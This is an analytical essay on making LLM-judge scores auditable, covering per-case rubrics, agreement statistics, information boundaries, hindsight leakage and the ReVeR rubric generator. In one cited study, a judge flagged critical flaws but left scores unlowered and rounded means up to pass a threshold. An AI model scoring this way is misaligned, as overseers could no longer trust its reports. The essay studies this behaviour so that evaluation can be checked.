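# Rubrics Written at Evaluation Time from Disclosed Context, and Whether They Make LLM-Judged Scores More Auditable

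## LLM judges, rubrics and what it means to audit a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's output. Developers use LLM judges for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a summary, a piece of medical advice or a letter. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way to evaluate language models and cite hundreds of documented industry deployments. A judge usually returns a number, sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation, and people who rely on the number may want to know whether the response deserved it.

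One proposed way to make a score checkable is to have a language model write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each case at evaluation time. The rubric may draw only on the disclosed context, which is everything the judge sees except the response. The judge then gives a verdict on each criterion and supports it with a verbatim quote and a short written rationale.

### Why a model does the marking

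A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a letter, because no answer key lists every acceptable letter. Older automatic metrics instead measure how closely a response resembles a reference text, so they penalize sound answers in different words and reward copies of the reference. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a systematization of research on grading open-text legal answers, reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and at 0.07 with BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the texts.

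Human experts can recognise the sound answer, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Model judges are attractive by comparison because, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), they scale, adapt to new tasks and cost little.

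### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) treats the judge as a function whose inputs are the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, reference material. The function can return a result, an explanation and feedback. In *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), the item may be one response, a pair or a longer list, and the result may accordingly be a score, a ranking or a selection.

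In practice, all of this is text in a prompt. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains the question, the response, and instructions for the judge to rate the response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" and to give step-by-step reasoning followed by an integer. The template has no rule for combining the three qualities into that integer.

### The tenant's letter

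Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot: "The heating has been off since 3 January. Write to my landlord asking for a repair by Friday. Keep it under 120 words and don't threaten legal action." The chatbot writes a 96-word letter, Response A, that meets the other requests and ends with "If it is not fixed by then, I will have to consider my options."

The tenant also owes three weeks' rent, according to a file the judge does not see. The debt is hidden information, meaning that it is relevant to the case but withheld from the judge.

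The judge returns "8 out of 10, clear and polite."

A holistic judgement gives one overall score with no separate verdicts behind it. A holistic judge can still use a written scale. *RubriX* (2026) describes an evaluation toolkit, Ragas, that lets the user write a description for each score level, typically 1 to 5. The judge gives the whole response a single score by picking the level that fits best, and adds written feedback.

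*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic ones, in which each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. For the tenant's letter, "tone" would be an analytic dimension and "contains no threat of legal action" an atomic criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for criterion-by-criterion scoring, shows the usual mechanics. The software sends the judge one criterion per call, and the judge returns one of three verdicts (met, unmet or cannot assess) with an explanation of one or two sentences. Separate calls are meant to reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. For example, a polite letter could get credit for obeying instructions simply because it is polite.

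Separate verdicts also show where a judge is weak. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it caught 70% of the overly brief responses but only 14% of the verbose ones. An overall score would have hidden that difference, which matters to anyone who sets a word limit.

### One rubric for many cases, or one for each

A rubric criterion can be general enough to fit almost any request, such as "Follows the user's instructions", or specific to one request, such as "Asks for the repair by Friday". *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A general rubric might require a response to include all relevant clinical facts, while a rubric for a single case might require guidance on acetaminophen dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg. The judge must already know the relevant facts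 to apply the general criterion. The specific criterion states more of what the response must contain, although the judge may still need medical knowledge to tell whether the dose is right.

*RubricRAG* (2026) compares four settings on health questions: no rubric, five broad axes such as accuracy and completeness, 37 finer criteria that many questions share, and criteria specific to each question.

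The finest setting requires a lot of expert labour. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. That is about ten criteria per conversation, and none of them helps with a new conversation. This has led to interest in having a language model write the criteria when each case arrives, which Chen and colleagues call on-the-fly generation. Since experts then neither write the standard nor take responsibility for it, someone has to be able to check what the model wrote.

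### Scoring one response or comparing two

The tenant's judge scored a single response, which researchers call pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences for training, and pointwise scoring with tasks that need an absolute score, such as grading and educational feedback.

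Either format can be used with or without a rubric. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses one pairwise prompt of each kind. The prompt without a rubric tells the judge to consider "as many factors as possible" and choose between the candidates. The one with a rubric lists criteria and, for each criterion, requires the judge to pass or fail each candidate and say which is better.

A bare preference is harder to check than a bare score in one respect, because it doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. If a judge prefers Response A to a longer letter, both letters might break the tenant's rules, with A breaking fewer. Nagl makes a similar objection to pairwise grading of exams, that a preference ranks a script among others but gives no reasons tied to criteria and no grade that would hold if the group of candidates changed. This may not matter for a leaderboard.

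### What makes a score auditable

Nagl's definition of auditable grading comes from examination law, which treats a grade as the application of a stated standard and entitles the candidate to know the essential reasons for it. Grading is auditable when someone can check the standard, its application to the individual script, and the final decision. The definition needs little change for model evaluation, where the standard is the set of criteria, the application is the set of verdicts and any support for them, and the decision is the final score and the rule that produced it.

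What could a reviewer check in "8 out of 10, clear and polite"?

The standard consists of two adjectives. The tenant made four requests (a letter asking for a repair, a deadline, a word limit and no legal threat), and nothing in the verdict shows that the judge considered any of them. To check how the judge applied the standard, the reviewer can read Response A, find it clear and polite, and count 96 words, but this only grades the letter again. The reviewer still can't tell whether the judge counted the words or noticed the closing sentence, which is the only debatable part of the letter because "consider my options" could be read as a veiled legal threat or as ordinary firmness.

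The 8 doesn't show why the judge held back two points. It may have deducted them for the closing sentence or for a dull opening, or it may rarely give a 10 to anything. A reviewer who thinks the closing sentence breaks the tenant's instruction and a reviewer who thinks it harmless could both accept an 8 without learning that they disagree. If the judge had returned "contains no threat of legal action: met" and quoted the closing sentence, the first reviewer would have a specific verdict to dispute.

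The decision counts as a separate part because a score does not always follow from the verdicts. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an LLM judge audited 23 research packages containing deliberately planted flaws. It flagged one type of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, yet the score for the relevant dimension did not fall to the level the rubric prescribed. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. A reader would need both the findings and the scores to see that the judge had caught the flaw but had not lowered the score as prescribed.

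*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) defines auditability more strictly, for rules that state a principle, such as informed consent, and leave its application open. It requires a ranked and exactly reproducible account of how much each reference example contributed to the verdict. A narrative rationale does not qualify, so an LLM judge automatically fails. A judge with a rubric might still meet Nagl's three parts, which are a weaker requirement because they concern what another person can verify from outside the system rather than what caused the verdict inside it.

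### Accuracy, reliability and agreement

A score can be open to audit and still be wrong. Nagl recounts a Polish study in which an LLM judge had the examining committee's own criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A score can also be right but hard to audit. A panel of housing advisers may agree that Response A deserves 8 out of 10, but their agreement would not make the bare verdict easier to check.

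Accuracy means the score is right by the standard in question. Reliability, loosely, means the score stays stable when someone repeats the measurement. Open-ended work seldom has an independent record of the right score, so researchers mostly report agreement with human raters instead, using three measures.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters on categories after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

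kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the example of two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, Norman and colleagues find that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement may not fully explain the lower kappa, because their percentage excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. If their kappa includes those, it is lower partly because ties are harder to judge.

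Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales and penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' label exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale. Its weighted kappa was nevertheless 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

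For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that comes from real differences between the things scored. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a consistency version, which ignores a constant offset between raters, from an absolute-agreement version, which counts it as disagreement. As Nagl points out, a judge can correlate perfectly with human graders while giving every script three points too many, which doesn't affect the ranking but can change which scripts pass.

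All these figures need to be compared with how well human graders agree. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study that Nagl cites, a single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', so an LLM judge that reached 0.6 on such essays would agree with the professors about as well as another professor would. LLM judges appear to do better in medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects ten studies with kappas between judge and expert from 0.59 to 0.88.

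High reliability is easy to misread, because a judge can score consistently and still be biased. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of responses in both orders, and one small model, Qwen 3 8B, favoured the same position about 69% of the time. Its scores were almost perfectly repeatable, but this is less impressive because the experiment ran every model at the setting that minimises randomness. Several judges can also share an error. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but even the best judge's ranking correlated only weakly with the human ranking (rank correlation 0.33). In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more permissive than the stricter of the clinicians on a sample of 50 items.

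Agreement statistics also miss faults that would matter to anyone disputing a particular score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, finds large differences in severity between judges. It also raises a problem that human raters do not have, which is that the provider can change or withdraw the model without notice, even mid-study. Nagl cites a shift in severity of up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale after model updates, so an agreement figure holds only for the version of the judge tested.

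## What the judge may see

The judge that gave Response A an 8 did not see the file about the tenant's unpaid rent. Whether showing it the file would have led to a better score depends partly on what the score is for, though it is reasonable to expect a judge with more information to give better scores.

An information boundary is a rule about which material may influence the rubric and the verdicts. Let x be the user's request, c the rest of the disclosed context, y the response and R the rubric. The boundary allows these dependences and no others:

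R = G(x, c)

vᵢ = J(x, c, y, R)

Here G is the model that writes the rubric, J is the judge, and vᵢ is the verdict on criterion i. The response y does not appear in the first line, so G cannot fit the rubric to the answer being graded (some methods do derive criteria from observed responses). Hidden information, h, appears in neither line. This can be tested by changing h while keeping x, c and y the same. The rubric and the verdicts should not change, apart from the ordinary randomness of a language model. For example, Response A should get the same score even if the tenant owed nothing.

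The two lines constrain only the judge, but a fair score also needs c to match what the tested model had. Suppose someone adds the rent file to c, though the chatbot never had it. The judge still works entirely from disclosed context, but it may penalise the response for missing information the chatbot didn't have. If c instead leaves out material the chatbot had, the judge can't check how the response used it.

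### What to withhold, and why

A rubric writer who can see the rent file might well propose the criterion "Acknowledges the three weeks' arrears and offers a repayment date." This could even be good advice, since the landlord may raise the debt in reply. Response A fails the criterion, but the chatbot saw only a single message that did not mention rent, so it could have passed only by inventing a debt. Scoring with this criterion would penalize a model for keeping to the facts it had and reward one that guessed.

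By contrast, a writer can derive a criterion such as "Asks whether the landlord has any complaint against the tenant" from the request alone. Reviewers might still think it a poor criterion for a quick letter, but they could argue about that without seeing the file.

Other kinds of hidden information lead to other errors:

| Hidden information | A criterion it could produce | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
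| A reference answer, here a housing adviser's own letter | "Offers two times for an engineer's visit" | One writer's optional choice becomes a requirement, and sound letters that differ lose marks |
| A preference label, showing that the tenant chose a longer letter | "Describes how the cold affects the household" | The rubric works backwards from the winner, so its agreement with the tenant's choice proves little |
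| A rival response that mentions the tenancy agreement | "Refers to the tenancy agreement" | Response A's score depends on which letter happened to accompany it |
| The later outcome, a repair on Thursday | "Is firm enough to get a prompt repair" | Luck counts as quality, since the landlord may have booked the engineer before the letter arrived |

In pairwise comparison the judge has to see both responses, so the rule against rivals can apply only to the writing of the rubric.

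### How evaluators enforce a boundary

The most direct method is for code to build each prompt from a fixed list of fields and save it, so that anyone with the saved prompt can check what the model saw. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for a benchmark in which AI companions talk to simulated users. The tested companion sees the user's age and gender and a summary of earlier conversations. The model that plays the user also sees the full persona, including what the user wants and which facts the user will disclose only after the companion has earned some trust. The judge sees all of that plus the scoring rules.

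This is meant to stop the companion being tested from reading the list of undisclosed facts and reciting them without getting the user to share them. The judge can see information the companion can't. For example, the scoring rules penalise pushing solutions on a user who did not ask for them, but make an exception when the hidden profile says the user wants advice. This exception is easier to defend than the rent criterion, because the companion has 20 turns to find out what the user wants.

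Access to information can also be limited by date. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that write investment research as of a given day. The agents have no access to the live web and instead search a collection of more than 100 million articles through a server that returns only those published on or before the cutoff date. If the evaluators detect any leak of later information, they discard the whole run instead of deducting points. The filter relies on software that extracts each article's publication date, so a misdated article could pass unnoticed.

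The agent's date cutoff in FinanceHarness does not apply to the judge. The judge sees criteria about facts that an agent could find before the cutoff, as well as criteria about outcomes that became verifiable only afterwards. This makes sense for a forecast, because the user asked what would happen.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two human auditors to check whether criteria made sense given the judge's material, which neither a field list nor a date filter can do. The benchmark has 300 tasks for AI agents, such as sorting email or reconstructing a floor plan from a video. For a sample of 180 tasks, the auditors read the task, the rubric and the evidence available to the grader. They found that the criteria rested on evidence the grader really had in 175 tasks, or 97.2%. The share was 100% for professional dialogues, 98% for general office work and 94% for tasks with images,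 video or documents. The auditors also found that 96.1% of the rubrics covered the main conditions for success and that 94.4% fitted the ability the task was supposed to measure.

This result is good, but it doesn't carry over directly to rubrics written at evaluation time, because human authors curated Claw-Eval's rubrics, a second author reviewed them, and pilot runs tested them before release. The audit question also covers only the grader's evidence. The rent criterion would pass the audit if the judge had the rent file, so an auditor of the tenant's rubric would also have to check whether the chatbot had the file.

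### What the judge already knows

All of these methods control text, but a verdict also depends on the judge's parameters, usually written θ, which store what the model learned in training. A fuller version of the second line is therefore:

vᵢ = J_θ(x, c, y, R)

If h appeared in the training data, removing it from the prompt does not remove it from θ.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured how much this kind of knowledge affects forecasts. Each of 15 models received monthly snapshots of US economic data, containing only what agencies had published at the time, and produced eight market hypotheses with a predicted direction for each. Jia prepared four versions of every prompt:

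- one with the date and other context that could identify the period
- one with the date but without that context
- one with neither
- one with the true data under a false date, 66 months away from the real one

The outcome measure was the difference between the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and the share in 36 calm months. Some difference is legitimate, because the data look worse in a crisis. But a model that reasons only from the data should show the same difference whether or not the prompt includes the date. The effect of the date is therefore:

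date effect = difference with the date only − difference with neither date nor context

The effect was clearly positive, at 14 to 42 percentage points, in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025. It was indistinguishable from zero in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. When the dates were false, pessimism in the ten models with a positive effect followed the date on the label instead of the data. Data from an ordinary month tended to get crisis predictions if the label named a crisis month.

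Removing the date only partly prevents leakage. Jia treats the results without dates as a lower bound on leakage, because masking removes the trigger but not the model's knowledge. Some models could also work out when the data came from. GPT-5.5 named the right year for 100% of the masked snapshots from 2005 to 2024. In GPT-5.4-mini, the surrounding context accounted for 19 of the total 34 percentage points, more than the date itself, so deleting only the dates would have left most of the leakage.

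Telling the model to disregard what it knows doesn't appear to work well either. Jia cites an earlier study that found a 52% performance gap between models told to ignore later events and models that did not know about them.

A safer choice is a model whose knowledge ends before the events in question, but the evaluator then needs to know where it ends. Jia estimated this by asking models about market outcomes month by month until their recall collapsed. The estimated cutoffs spanned 22 months across the 12 models that had usable recall. Seven of these models had an official cutoff from the vendor, and for five of those seven the estimate was earlier, by up to eight months. Some providers also turn on web search by default, which lets the model look up what happened regardless of its cutoff.

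Jia tested forecasters, not judges, so applying the finding to judges is an inference. It seems fairly safe when the judge assesses work about public events. For example, a model writing a rubric for an investment memo from August 2008 may include "Warns of a severe credit crisis" even with no hidden text in its prompt. A rule that each criterion must cite the disclosed context would block criteria with no basis in the memo's data but still allow selective ones. The data probably contain some warning signs along with many reassuring ones, and the model can use hindsight to choose among them.

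The tenant's debt is a different matter. It is private and almost certainly absent from any training data, so withholding the file is enough.

### The case for an answer key

A judge can't detect some errors from the disclosed context alone. If the tenant had asked how long a landlord has by law to restore heating, a judge without a reference answer would have to know the answer or work it out. Its verdicts are probably least reliable on questions it can't answer itself, where a confident wrong response looks much like a right one. With a reference answer, the judge can compare the response against it, which is usually easier.

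In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea. Each training case has a question x, a rubric R and a source passage g from a scientific or technical document. The model in training sees only x. The judge sees x, g, R and the response y, and scores the response on five to ten weighted criteria, so its verdict is J(x, g, y, R) in the notation above. Bhattarai and colleagues compare the judge to "an examiner with an answer key". A larger model writes the questions and rubrics once, in advance, and a smaller, cheaper model can then do the repeated judging because it sees the passage.

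Bhattarai and colleagues used the method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 100,000 questions. Its average rubric score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. These scores come from the same judge that supplied the training signal, so part of the gain could reflect habits that this judge scores highly. The judge's preferences are less likely to explain the gains on outside tests with fixed answers. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They did only one training run and did not check the judge against human graders.

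Judging a model against information it never saw seems fair when the model could have known the information, could have found it out, or had the task of predicting it. The science passages meet the first condition because they contain published science, which a well-trained model might know, as in a closed-book exam. The facts about the companion's user and the investment outcomes each meet one of the other conditions. The tenant's debt meets none, because it was a private fact that nobody could have known from the message. It was therefore not acceptable to hold the chatbot to the rent file.

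Sometimes a judge needs a fact hidden from the assistant because its verdict is about that fact. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studies how much people reveal about themselves to an AI assistant with a memory. One of its judges decides whether a message narrows down the user's true income, occupation or other attribute, so it receives the true profile, which the assistant never sees. Without the profile, the judge could tell that a message sounds revealing, but not whether it points towards the user's true attributes.

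An LLM judge can miss unsupported claims if it doesn't see the document they should be based on. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems that play psychiatric patients in 25-turn interviews, each based on a fixed profile. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether the profile supported the clinical claims and whether the patient's story stayed consistent. The first judge gave one system, Patient-Ψ, 4.97 for consistency but 1.27 for support. A judge with only the transcript could have seen that the stories were consistent, but not that much of what the patients said had no basis in the profile.

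This example fits the boundary, although it may look like a case for privileged judges. The simulated patients worked from the same profile, and only the interviewer was blind to it. The profile therefore belongs in c, and leaving it out would wrongly give the judges less context than the patients had. Even with a fixed profile as the standard, the two judges disagreed considerably about how severe the faults were, giving the new system, PsyInterviewee, 3.68 and 2.31 for support.

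### Can judges use the context they have?

Limiting what judges may see is useful only if they can work properly from the material they are given. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Context Matter?* with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses, each pair with a source text that the responses were supposed to rely on. In one example about a basketball draft, the worse response adds a claim, unsupported by the source text, about a later draft.

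The judge had to choose the better of two responses by a fixed order of priorities. It should prefer a refusal if the source text did not contain the answer, and an answer over a refusal if it did. Between two answers, it should prefer the one more faithful to the text, then the more complete, then the more concise. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the responses in swapped order the second time, and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

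The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. Its results varied greatly with the type of pair:

| What separated the two responses | o1's score |
|---|---|
| One refused although the text contained the answer | 96.0% |
| One rightly refused because the text did not contain the answer | 48.4% |
| One was more faithful to the text (questions / summaries) | 84.4% / 59.2% |
| One was more complete (questions / summaries) | 48.4% / 63.7% |
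| One was more concise (questions / summaries) | 15.3% / 27.0% |

The second row matters most for an information boundary. No model scored above 52.0% on those pairs, so judges often preferred an invented answer to an honest statement that the text did not contain the answer. In the tenant's case, such a judge might favour a letter with made-up details over one that kept to the message. A judge also needs to recognise missing information to tell when it cannot assess a criterion.

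A rubric tells the judge what to look for, and Xu and colleagues tried something similar by giving judges only the priority that applied to each pair. Scores improved a little, mostly for conciseness and correct refusals, but judges still changed their choice when the order of the pair changed. MiniCheck, a model built to detect unsupported claims, did better than o1 on one task, the faithfulness of summaries, scoring 70.4% to o1's 59.2%.

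In GPT-4o's review of the explanations from six of the judges, many correct choices rested on the wrong grounds. Counting only choices that rested on the right criterion lowered the scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

Xu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a judge will use the right documents just because it has them.

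### What the boundary costs

Withholding a reference answer presumably lowers accuracy on some tasks, but it is hard to establish by how much. Bhattarai and colleagues never tested their method without giving the judge the source passage, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the passage and how much from the rubric.

Ye and colleagues made the closest measurement by varying the evidence available to an LLM judge. In the first condition, the judge received the complete transcript of an agent's work and the grading program's source code. In the second, it also received the full server logs, which recorded what the agent had done. The benchmark's coded checks had found 27 safety violations and 118 failures to recover from errors.

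| Judge's evidence | Safety violations missed | Recovery failures missed | False alarms in 50 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grading code | 12 of 27 | 15 of 118 | 0 |
| The same, plus full server logs | 12 of 27 | 16 of 118 | 2 |

The extra evidence did not help the judge, which still missed the same 12 safety violations. Human reviewers who did not know which system had flagged the violations confirmed that all 12 were real. Code caught them by matching the agent's actions against a list of forbidden ones. The judge had the same rules and records but did not apply the rules reliably over a long text. This result covers only one judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) and one kind of evidence, logs, which do not supply correct answers as an answer key does. But in Nagl's Polish example, the judge had an answer key and still marked far too generously.

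How much a judge's scoring suffers without a reference probably depends on how much of the standard the request contains. The tenant's message includes its requirements, so a judge loses little by working from the message alone. A question about a drug dose contains almost none of what a judge needs to mark the answer, so withholding a reliable reference is usually the wrong choice for such questions. Evaluators can often avoid the dilemma by giving the same dosing guideline to the tested model and the judge, which makes the guideline part of c. To test what the model knows unaided, they need a privileged judge and should disclose that.

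Outsiders may be unable to repeat a privileged judge's work. Xiao and colleagues release their research questions but keep the rubrics private to protect the integrity of the scores. This is understandable, because developers could train on published criteria, but it prevents outside readers from checking the standard.

The boundary is also wrong when the evaluator wants to know whether people were better off. A housing charity that runs the tenant's chatbot should care whether the heating came back on, and it may find that landlords often answer these letters by demanding unpaid rent. That would be a serious problem with the service, even though no letter would deserve a lower mark for it. The charity could record outcomes in a separate measure and let the chatbot see the rent file. The debt would then be part of c, so a criterion about it would be fair.

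## Writing the rubric from the disclosed material

The information boundary determines what a rubric writer may use, but not how to turn a request into criteria. Two careful people could write different rubrics from the tenant's message, even though it is only three sentences long.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, a system released in October 2026 that uses two small language models. A generator writes a rubric from the user's instruction alone, without seeing any response, and a judge scores each response against that rubric. The generator's prompt has a slot for further context, such as a document, but Liu and Wang left it empty in all their experiments. Their results therefore apply to requests that can stand alone, like the tenant's.

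### From request to criteria

The generator first identifies what the user wants to receive. The tenant wants a letter ready to send, so even a good list of tips on dealing with landlords would fail.

It then lists the explicit requirements and how binding each one is. Liu and Wang instruct it to preserve the strength of the user's wording. Numerical limits and words such as "must" and "exactly" can produce mandatory criteria, but "maybe" and "if useful" cannot. If the tenant had added "maybe mention that I have a baby", a letter that left out the baby should not lose points.

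Users also leave some requirements unstated because they take them for granted. The generator may infer these from the user's goal, the context or the normal features of that type of task, but it may not invent preferences, formatting rules or specific content. The housing adviser's criterion "Offers two times for an engineer's visit" would break this rule.

Reasoning about likely failures helps the generator write criteria that catch them, especially in responses that look fine at first. For example, a letter that asks for a repair "as soon as possible" reads well but omits the deadline, and one that mentions "my legal rights" may amount to a threat.

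The next step is to make each criterion atomic, so "Asks for a repair by Friday in under 120 words" becomes two criteria. Liu and Wang also discourage adjectives such as "clear" and "helpful" unless the criterion ties them to something observable. For example, their prompt suggests replacing "a professional tone" with an objective, analytical tone that avoids "I" and exclamation marks.

Each criterion is labeled either a hard rule or a principle. A hard rule is an explicit, non-negotiable requirement that a response either meets or doesn't. A principle is a quality that a response can have to some degree, and the judge scores it from 0 to 100. In the final score, principles only break ties between responses that meet the same number of hard rules. Importance alone doesn't make a criterion a hard rule. The only hard rule that doesn't have to be explicit is basic factual correctness, which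 counts as one if an error would make the response worthless, as when a programmer asks for a software library and gets the name of one that doesn't exist.

A grounded rubric also needs a source quote attached to each criterion where one exists, a step ReVeR lacks. ReVeR's prompt does include a test of whether a competent evaluator could derive each criterion from the instruction, the context or the type of task. But the generator applies this test to its own work, and the finished rubric contains nothing that would let a reader repeat it.

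In one case from RubricBench, a test set of 1,147 response pairs with expert-written rubrics, a user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings." Rubric-ARM, a rival system, produced a hard rule that the response must multiply the given annual amount by the number of years, although the request doesn't say that the amount is annual. A reader could have spotted this assumption quickly if the rubric had shown the user's words next to the criterion. Rubric-ARM's judge then preferred a response that assumed 3% interest and got the sum wrong over one that asked for the interest rate. ReVeR's rubric required correct arithmetic and allowed a response either to ask for the missing figures or to state its assumptions.

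The last step is to remove duplicate and unnecessary criteria. Liu and Wang tell the generator to keep a criterion only if several quite different good responses could meet it, it would still be useful for responses nobody has written yet, it captures a real success or failure, and it adds something to the other criteria. Without this step, a rubric might contain both "Asks for a repair by Friday" and "Does not leave out the deadline", and a letter that omitted the deadline would lose two marks. Some rubrics end up very short. In one of the prompt's examples, the user asks the model to reply with the word READY, and the rubric is one hard rule that the response consists of that word.

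### The tenant's rubric

These steps could give the following rubric for the letter to the landlord:

| Criterion | Source quote | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The letter is under 120 words | "Keep it under 120 words" | Stated |
| C2. It asks for a repair by Friday | "asking for a repair by Friday" | Stated |
| C3. It contains no threat of legal action | "don't threaten legal action" | Stated |
| C4. It says since when the heating has been off | "The heating has been off since 3 January" | The fact is stated, the requirement inferred |
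| C5. Its tone suits a letter from a tenant to a landlord | None | Inferred |

C1, C2 and C3 are hard rules with a clear source, although it is unclear whether the greeting and signature count towards C1's word limit. That would matter only for a letter close to 120 words.

C4 is harder to classify. The quote proves that the heating has been off since 3 January, so a letter with a different date would be wrong. It doesn't prove that the letter has to include the date, because the tenant told the chatbot when the heating failed but didn't ask it to pass this on. The requirement comes from a general expectation that tenants say in a repair request how long the fault has lasted. This is sensible, but someone could object that the landlord already knows.

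Nothing in the message directly supports C5. The closest passage is "Write to my landlord", which identifies the reader but not the tone. A model told to quote something for every criterion might well attach that passage anyway, which would make the rubric look better grounded than it is. Leaving the quote out and marking the criterion as inferred is more honest.

C5 also uses the kind of adjective that Liu and Wang advise against. The wording "Makes the request firmly, without insults or pleading" would be easier to judge, but it would add preferences the tenant never expressed, and some tenants are on joking terms with their landlords. Making an inferred criterion more precise can therefore make it less faithful to the request, and I see no wording of C5 that avoids this entirely.

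C3 and C5 can also overlap. A judge who reads "I will have to consider my options" as a threat might fail the letter on both criteria for the same sentence. The rubric can prevent this by assigning threats to C3 and everything else to C5.

### How ReVeR learned to write rubrics

Small models don't write good rubrics without training, so Liu and Wang had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produce examples for them to imitate. They started from 41,388 preference triples, each containing a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. For each triple, the larger model wrote a rubric from the request alone. It then judged each response in a separate session, without being shown the other response or told which was preferred.

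Liu and Wang used the preference label only at this point. They kept a triple if the preferred response had scored higher and discarded it otherwise, without changing the rubric or the verdicts. This left 30,310 triples, or 73%. In 74% of the discarded triples, the less-preferred response had scored higher. Another 20% were ties, and 6% had malformed output.

Liu and Wang call the procedure label-blind because the larger model could not work backwards from the winner. The labels still have some influence, because the small generator learns only from rubrics that led to the expected winner. Suppose two letters both keep to the word limit, ask for a repair by Friday and avoid threats. A rubric of C1, C2 and C3 would produce a tie, and the filter would discard it even though it is faithful to the request. But ties made up only about 5% of all triples, so this effect was probably weak.

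The rubrics that survived had 4.9 criteria on average, and 56% of the criteria were hard rules. Liu and Wang measured preference accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the system scores the preferred response higher. Training raised average accuracy across eleven sets of test pairs from 57.0% to 68.1%, compared with 71.7% for the larger model. Since they trained the generator and the judge together, the gain doesn't show how much the rubrics alone improved.

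### Criteria taken from responses

Other developers let the rubric writer see responses. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this most directly, writing a rubric for each question from the question and the answer being evaluated. The aim is to give useful advice for revision, so it makes sense to look at the answer's particular weaknesses. A rubric writer who had read Response A might add the criterion "Avoids veiled threats". But then the standard would depend partly on the letter being judged, and a different letter to the same landlord would be judged by different criteria.

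Two human raters compared CriticGen's rubrics with a fixed nine-item checklist on 240 question-and-answer pairs, mostly from mathematics and reasoning. On a five-point scale, they gave the rubrics 3.97 for relevance and the checklist 3.33. The difference in coverage was smaller, 4.24 against 4.03. This supports writing a rubric for each case, but it doesn't show that reading the answer helped, because the comparison didn't include rubrics written from the question alone.

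*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses responses only to prepare training data. It gives a model a request with its preferred and rejected responses, labeled as such, and asks for criteria that explain the preference. It then keeps the rubrics that lead a judge to the same preference. The generator trained on this data receives only the request when it writes a new rubric, so the information boundary holds at evaluation time.

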